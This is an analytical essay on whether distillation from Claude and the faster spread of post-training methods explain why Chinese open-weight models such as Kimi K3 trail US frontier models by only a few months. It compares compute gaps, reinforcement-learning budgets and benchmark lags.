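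The ministry's point about timing is a good answer to the claim about Fable. The public had had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's outputs could have affected at most the last stage of K3's training. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the White House's claim either. It mentions a single distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, apparently Z.ai's failed attempt, and says that the requests Anthropic traced to Moonshot went mostly to Opus models. Several researchers also noted the lack of public evidence at the time, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

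The timing argument does not rebut the broader charge, since older Claude models had been available for months. Anthropic gives specific volumes and says it traced some accounts to named researchers. But only Anthropic can see its records, and it has an interest in the conclusion. It supports export controls on chips and argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models.

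Outsiders have only indirect evidence of which models were trained on another model's outputs. Some analysts compare the words that different models overuse, and one comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, was unsure how much weight to give this comparison, having also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

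### How many months distillation saves

The number of exchanges does not indicate how much they improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. The published estimates of distillation's benefit are informed guesses.

Ho guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow the tenfold gap between the leaders and their poorer rivals without closing it. The R1-distilled Qwen models suggest that reaching the same score without distillation takes several times as much compute on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred times as much on MATH, so the estimate depends heavily on the test. For a wider range of abilities, Ho cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after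 training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training also included other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Ho also points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they come from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

A compute saving can be turned into time with an assumption about growth. If the leaders' training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a saving by a factor *s* is worth

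12 × log *s* / log *g* months.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold saving in compute is worth about eight months and a twofold saving about five. Both figures are probably too high for distillation between rivals, because the saving doesn't apply to all the compute a follower needs. The follower still has to do its own pretraining, experiments and reinforcement learning. The figures are also too high because leaders use distillation themselves. Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models, and they can do it with full probabilities and complete traces. Distillation therefore shortens the lag only by the difference between what followers and leaders gain from it.

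Lambert puts the benefit much lower, writing in Interconnects that distillation had contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". In their July discussion, Lambert and Brand accepted that Chinese laboratories use American models' outputs for fine-tuning. Lambert thought this might gain them a few months in a specific field by giving them examples to start from. He argued that the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, where a rival's model is much less useful. It could, for example, judge the student model's attempts, but a large training run might need 20 to 40 million attempts, and using a top closed model to judge them all would be slow and extremely expensive.

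Anthropic says DeepSeek and Z.ai used Claude to grade answers, which partly conflicts with this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have covered less than 1% of the attempts in a run of 20 million, which fits Lambert's argument. The volumes in the September report are large enough to weaken that argument, at least for Alibaba, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those exchanges involved grading.

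Lambert's other argument is stronger. If good traces were enough to make a good model, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 by training on its freely available outputs, but nobody has. Researchers have repeatedly tried to improve open training sets by using a stronger model as the teacher, but according to Lambert, the best open set still relies on QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Nobody has explained why a better model is not always a better teacher.

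The accused companies' results also suggest that distillation does not decide who catches up, since more copying did not bring a better model. MiniMax had by far the largest volume in February but has never set an open-weight record on Epoch AI's index. Between May and July, Alibaba had more than six times Moonshot's volume and over 40 times Z.ai's, yet Z.ai and Moonshot produced that summer's record-setting models. The periods differ, and the figures cover only Claude.

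scaling01 looked for an effect on the trend instead, and found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. If large-scale distillation began then, it could be the cause. But scaling01 considers this a poor way to date it, because catching up may simply be easier than leading, and followers may have concentrated on the kinds of task the index measures.

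The fastest well-known catch-up did not require access to the leader's reasoning. R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning traces.

On this evidence, distillation probably saves a follower a few months on the skills it targets, and less on a broad index. Even a small saving could be important. If distillation saved Moonshot two months, K3 would have lagged by more than six months on the ECI without it, rather than 4.4. Distillation could also help soon after a model's release, since Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It would not help with any model that a leader kept to itself.

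Brand described the experiment that could replace these guesses. A developer would make two copies of a pretrained model, then fine-tune one on traces from the latest Claude and the other on traces from an open model two generations older. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The older open model is the right comparison because a follower without access to Claude would still have free traces to learn from. If the first copy finished 3 points higher on the ECI, distillation from Claude would be worth about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

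Brand doubts that anyone will publish such a result, because a company that had obtained Claude's traces would be revealing how it got them. Anthropic could run the experiment on its own models without that problem, and it has already done something similar. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on agentic tests, according to rud.is (2026), a security blog. In September, Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected, but it did not publish their size.

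## Whether post-training methods spread faster than pretraining scale

DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics without seeing its reasoning, so followers have ways to catch up besides distillation. To match a leader's model, a developer has to know the training method and have the necessary data, practice environments and computing power. If new post-training methods depend mainly on ideas and larger pretraining runs mainly on chips, followers should match a new method sooner, because any number of companies can use the same idea at once, while each chip can work for only one at a time.

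### How each ingredient reaches a follower

Sometimes the most useful thing to know is that something can be done. Ho of Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other laboratories commit serious effort once one has succeeded. Ho's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design and that it worked, but DeepMind did not publish the detailed architecture and training techniques until the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it needed about half the training compute.

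Papers provide the details, but they can take longer to have an effect. Kimi K3 uses an attention design from DeepSeek-V2 and a method of balancing work inside the model that builds on DeepSeek-V3's, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It also uses a method related to Gated Delta Networks, an academic idea from late 2024 that had reached frontier-scale models by mid-2026, as Interconnects notes. A change in architecture usually has to wait for the next pretraining run, whereas a developer can apply a new post-training method to a model it already has.

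Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs or talk to friends. Lambert says Silicon Valley researchers exchange technical secrets after work, while Chinese laboratories share more in public. Nobody has measured how fast knowledge spreads this way. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic then took another five months to release a product.

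Data and environments are harder to obtain. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 companies that sell practice environments for reinforcement learning. A copy of a website, where an agent can practise tasks such as ordering food, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Anthropic often signs exclusive contracts that prevent its rivals from buying the same environments. But Kourabi and Patel believe that the data company Surge also sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

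Training tasks are easiest to produce for coding. One automated method filtered 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects down to 21,336 tasks with usable tests. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Tasks in finance or medicine need paid experts, usually on contracts of at least three months. In this respect, post-training data spreads less freely than pretraining data, much of which anyone could collect from the internet.

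Computing power is the slowest of the three to spread, because followers have to buy or rent it, and US export controls limit what Chinese companies can get. The leaders' supply also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

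### Why the first reasoning models were cheap to match

Reasoning training needed little computing power at first. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a new method rather than a large increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. That estimate was too high, as DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $6 million that Epoch AI gives for training V3, R1's base model, at the same chip price. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached scores comparable to R1's with reinforcement learning that cost less than 1% as much as its base model's pretraining, although it had also been trained on R1's reasoning traces.

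A company that already had a good base model could try reasoning training at once, and R1-Zero showed that the basic method had few steps. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its progress for 18 months came from post-training. Several other laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1.

### Ho's case that compute still decides

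Ho argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that quick copying can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A shared idea helps a follower close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. Leaders also pick up ideas from others by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring researchers from poorer laboratories. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

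Followers also spend heavily on experiments, which they would need less if they could simply copy what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to estimate how much of each company's research spending on compute went into the final training of released models:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
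|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If followers could skip the leaders' failed experiments, they would spend a larger share on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does spend a larger share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a guess about the cost of its video model, and it could be as low as 12% if that model is excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

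Ho's last argument is that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would make further progress. This argument is stronger for pretraining than for early reasoning training, which took DeepSeek less than 12 days of computing. Ho allows that large breakthroughs such as reasoning models might be an exception.

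### How reinforcement learning became expensive

In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted by Epoch AI, that all companies were still spending little on this stage but were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. The few public figures since then show fast but uneven growth:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | $294,000, about 5% of the cost of training V3 |
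| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 10 times as much as o1, released four months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Probably under 5% of pretraining for all post-training |
| Alibaba's Qwen models, as of January 2026 | Around 5% of pretraining for all post-training |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5, by May 2026 | More than the pretraining of its base model |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, October 2026 | $2.6 million, about a fifth of pretraining |

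Kourabi and Patel estimated the Gemini and Qwen figures. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed the Composer figure, as reported in Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning, but not on pretraining. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $14 million at the price Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. Xiaomi spent nine times as much on reinforcement learning as DeepSeek had 21 months earlier. Relative to the estimated cost of pretraining, it spent nearly four times as much as DeepSeek.

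OpenAI may have reached that level much sooner. If o1's reinforcement learning cost about as much as R1's, then o3's reinforcement learning would have cost $3 million, or $10 million using Epoch AI's higher estimate for R1. Either figure is more than Xiaomi spent a year and a half later.

The compute used for reasoning training can't keep growing tenfold every few months. Epoch AI calculated that at this rate, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A follower would then find it as hard to get the compute for the leader's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining.

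### What Kimi K3 suggests about scale

According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot argues in its K3 technical report that open developers moved quickly on reinforcement learning and long reasoning but neglected model size, keeping most of their models near 1 trillion parameters. The report says the gap to the best closed models would keep widening if these developers kept applying better post-training to models of the same size.

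Moonshot responded with a much larger model, K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the previous generation, which had 1 trillion parameters, used 32 billion for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. If K3 trained on the same amount of text as K2, its pretraining took 3.25 times as much compute, and more if Moonshot added text. Moonshot also reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, which Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains as reaching the same prediction error with 40% of the compute. Together, the larger size and the efficiency gain would be equivalent to training K2 with about eight times as much compute. Measured in doublings, a little over half of that increase came from size.

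It is hard to say how much of K3's improvement on the ECI came from scale, because Moonshot expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. It trained nine specialised versions of K3 and combined them into one. It also created more than 51 million isolated computer environments for training and testing.

Xiaomi applied reinforcement learning to two models of different sizes, which makes the effects of size and post-training easier to compare. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, it raised the larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 58.4% to 72.6% and the smaller Flash model from 48.7% to 65.7%. Flash after reinforcement learning beat Pro before it, so $0.9 million of this training raised Flash's score on this test by more than Pro's initial lead. Pro was still 6.9 points ahead after both had been trained.

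Small experiments also suggest that a training budget is best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, leaving most of the budget for pretraining. K3 uses about 150 times as many parameters per token as the larger of these models, so the result may not hold at its scale.

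### What compute alone would predict

If compute alone decides, the lag should follow the compute gap in both eras. A rough formula turns one into the other. Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor *g* each year. A follower with equally good methods and 1/*k* of the compute is then where the leader was

12 × log *k* / log *g* months ago.

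Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as the K2 of a year earlier. If those rates are typical, *g* is 4 × 2.5 = 10, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by 12 months.

If methods spread quickly and scale does not, the lag should be well below this figure just after a new method appears and should move back towards it as spending on the method grows. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and counts the actual lag from the first closed model with a higher ECI score:

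| Open-weight model | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Lag predicted from compute | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 26 (GPT-4) | 17 months | 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 21 (GPT-4) | 16 months | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | none | 1 month |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 10 (o1) | 12 months | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 16 (GPT-5) | 14 months | 7 months |

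Compute clearly matters. The lag almost disappeared when Meta spent as much on a training run as the leaders did, and it had grown again by late 2025, when the best open-weight models used about a ninth of the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. But R1's lag was much shorter than its compute would predict, even if it is counted as four months, measured from the last leader R1 had passed. Ten months later, Kimi K2 Thinking was half as far behind as its compute would suggest, about the same proportion as for Llama 2. We would expect this pattern if a new method spreads first and the cost of using it rises afterwards.

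But the inputs are weak. The figure for o1 is Ho's guess, and Epoch AI calls its own figure for GPT-5 speculative. The growth rate is based partly on one Chinese company and may not apply to 2023. DeepSeek-V2 also fits the prediction partly by luck, because one more point would have cut its lag to about two months.

### Closed rivals as a control

Closed rivals with plenty of compute help to separate the effect of a chip shortage from everything else. If a rich rival is also slow, something other than chips must be holding it back. The clock for o1 starts with the December version:

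| Model to match | Closed rival with ample compute | Fastest open-weight follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra, 11 months | DeepSeek-V2, 14 months | 3 months |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.4 months | R1-0528, 5.3 months | 1.9 months |
| o3 | Grok 4, 2.8 months | Kimi K2.5, about 9 months | about 6 months |

Google had trained PaLM about a year before GPT-4 came out, so a shortage of chips can't have been the main reason Google needed 11 months to catch up. Both rich and poor laboratories caught up with o1 much faster. The gap between the two groups then tripled for o3, which used the same method with ten times as much reinforcement learning. The size of the jump doesn't explain the wider gap, because o3 was only about seven ECI points above R1, while the full o1 was about 12 above Llama 3.1-405B.

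Using Anthropic as the control weakens the result. xAI passed o3 quickly with Grok 4, but Anthropic, which also had far more compute than any Chinese developer, took more than seven months to pass it, with Claude Opus 4.5. The open-weight developers took only about two months longer than Anthropic, a gap no larger than with o1.

xAI's own record counts against the idea that compute alone decides. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute to train as R1, and the two scored about the same. In July 2026 Interconnects ranked Moonshot and Z.ai above Meta and Google DeepMind. Seven months earlier, by Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips and Meta's laboratory about 1 million. That ranking is one observer's judgement between major Google releases, and by late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind the leaders.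 Ample compute did not prevent a bad half-year, but it may have made recovery easier.

### Which explanation fits better

The idea that methods spread faster than scale explains R1 and the slower response to o3, neither of which compute alone can explain. It fits the 2026 data less well. The lag moved between about four and seven months on the ECI without a clear trend, but on this idea it should have kept growing as the leaders spent more on reinforcement learning.

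Followers may have kept pace by scaling up too, as Moonshot did with K3. Or training for agentic work may count as a new method, which would have started the cycle again in late 2025. That would fit the explanation, but the explanation is hard to disprove if a new cycle can be assumed whenever the lag falls. Ho's explanation of the flat trend is simpler. The overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much, so the capability gap hasn't either. But this doesn't explain why the lag is about half what a tenfold compute gap would predict, unless followers make up the rest through distillation and better use of their chips.

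Three catch-ups are too few to decide between these accounts, particularly when replacing xAI with Anthropic removes most of the difference between two of them. The leaders' current spending on reinforcement learning would be a better test, but they have not published it. If Anthropic or OpenAI now spends $200 million on one model, within the range Amodei foresaw, that is almost 80 times what Xiaomi spent on MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A lag of about five months would then be very hard to explain by compute alone.
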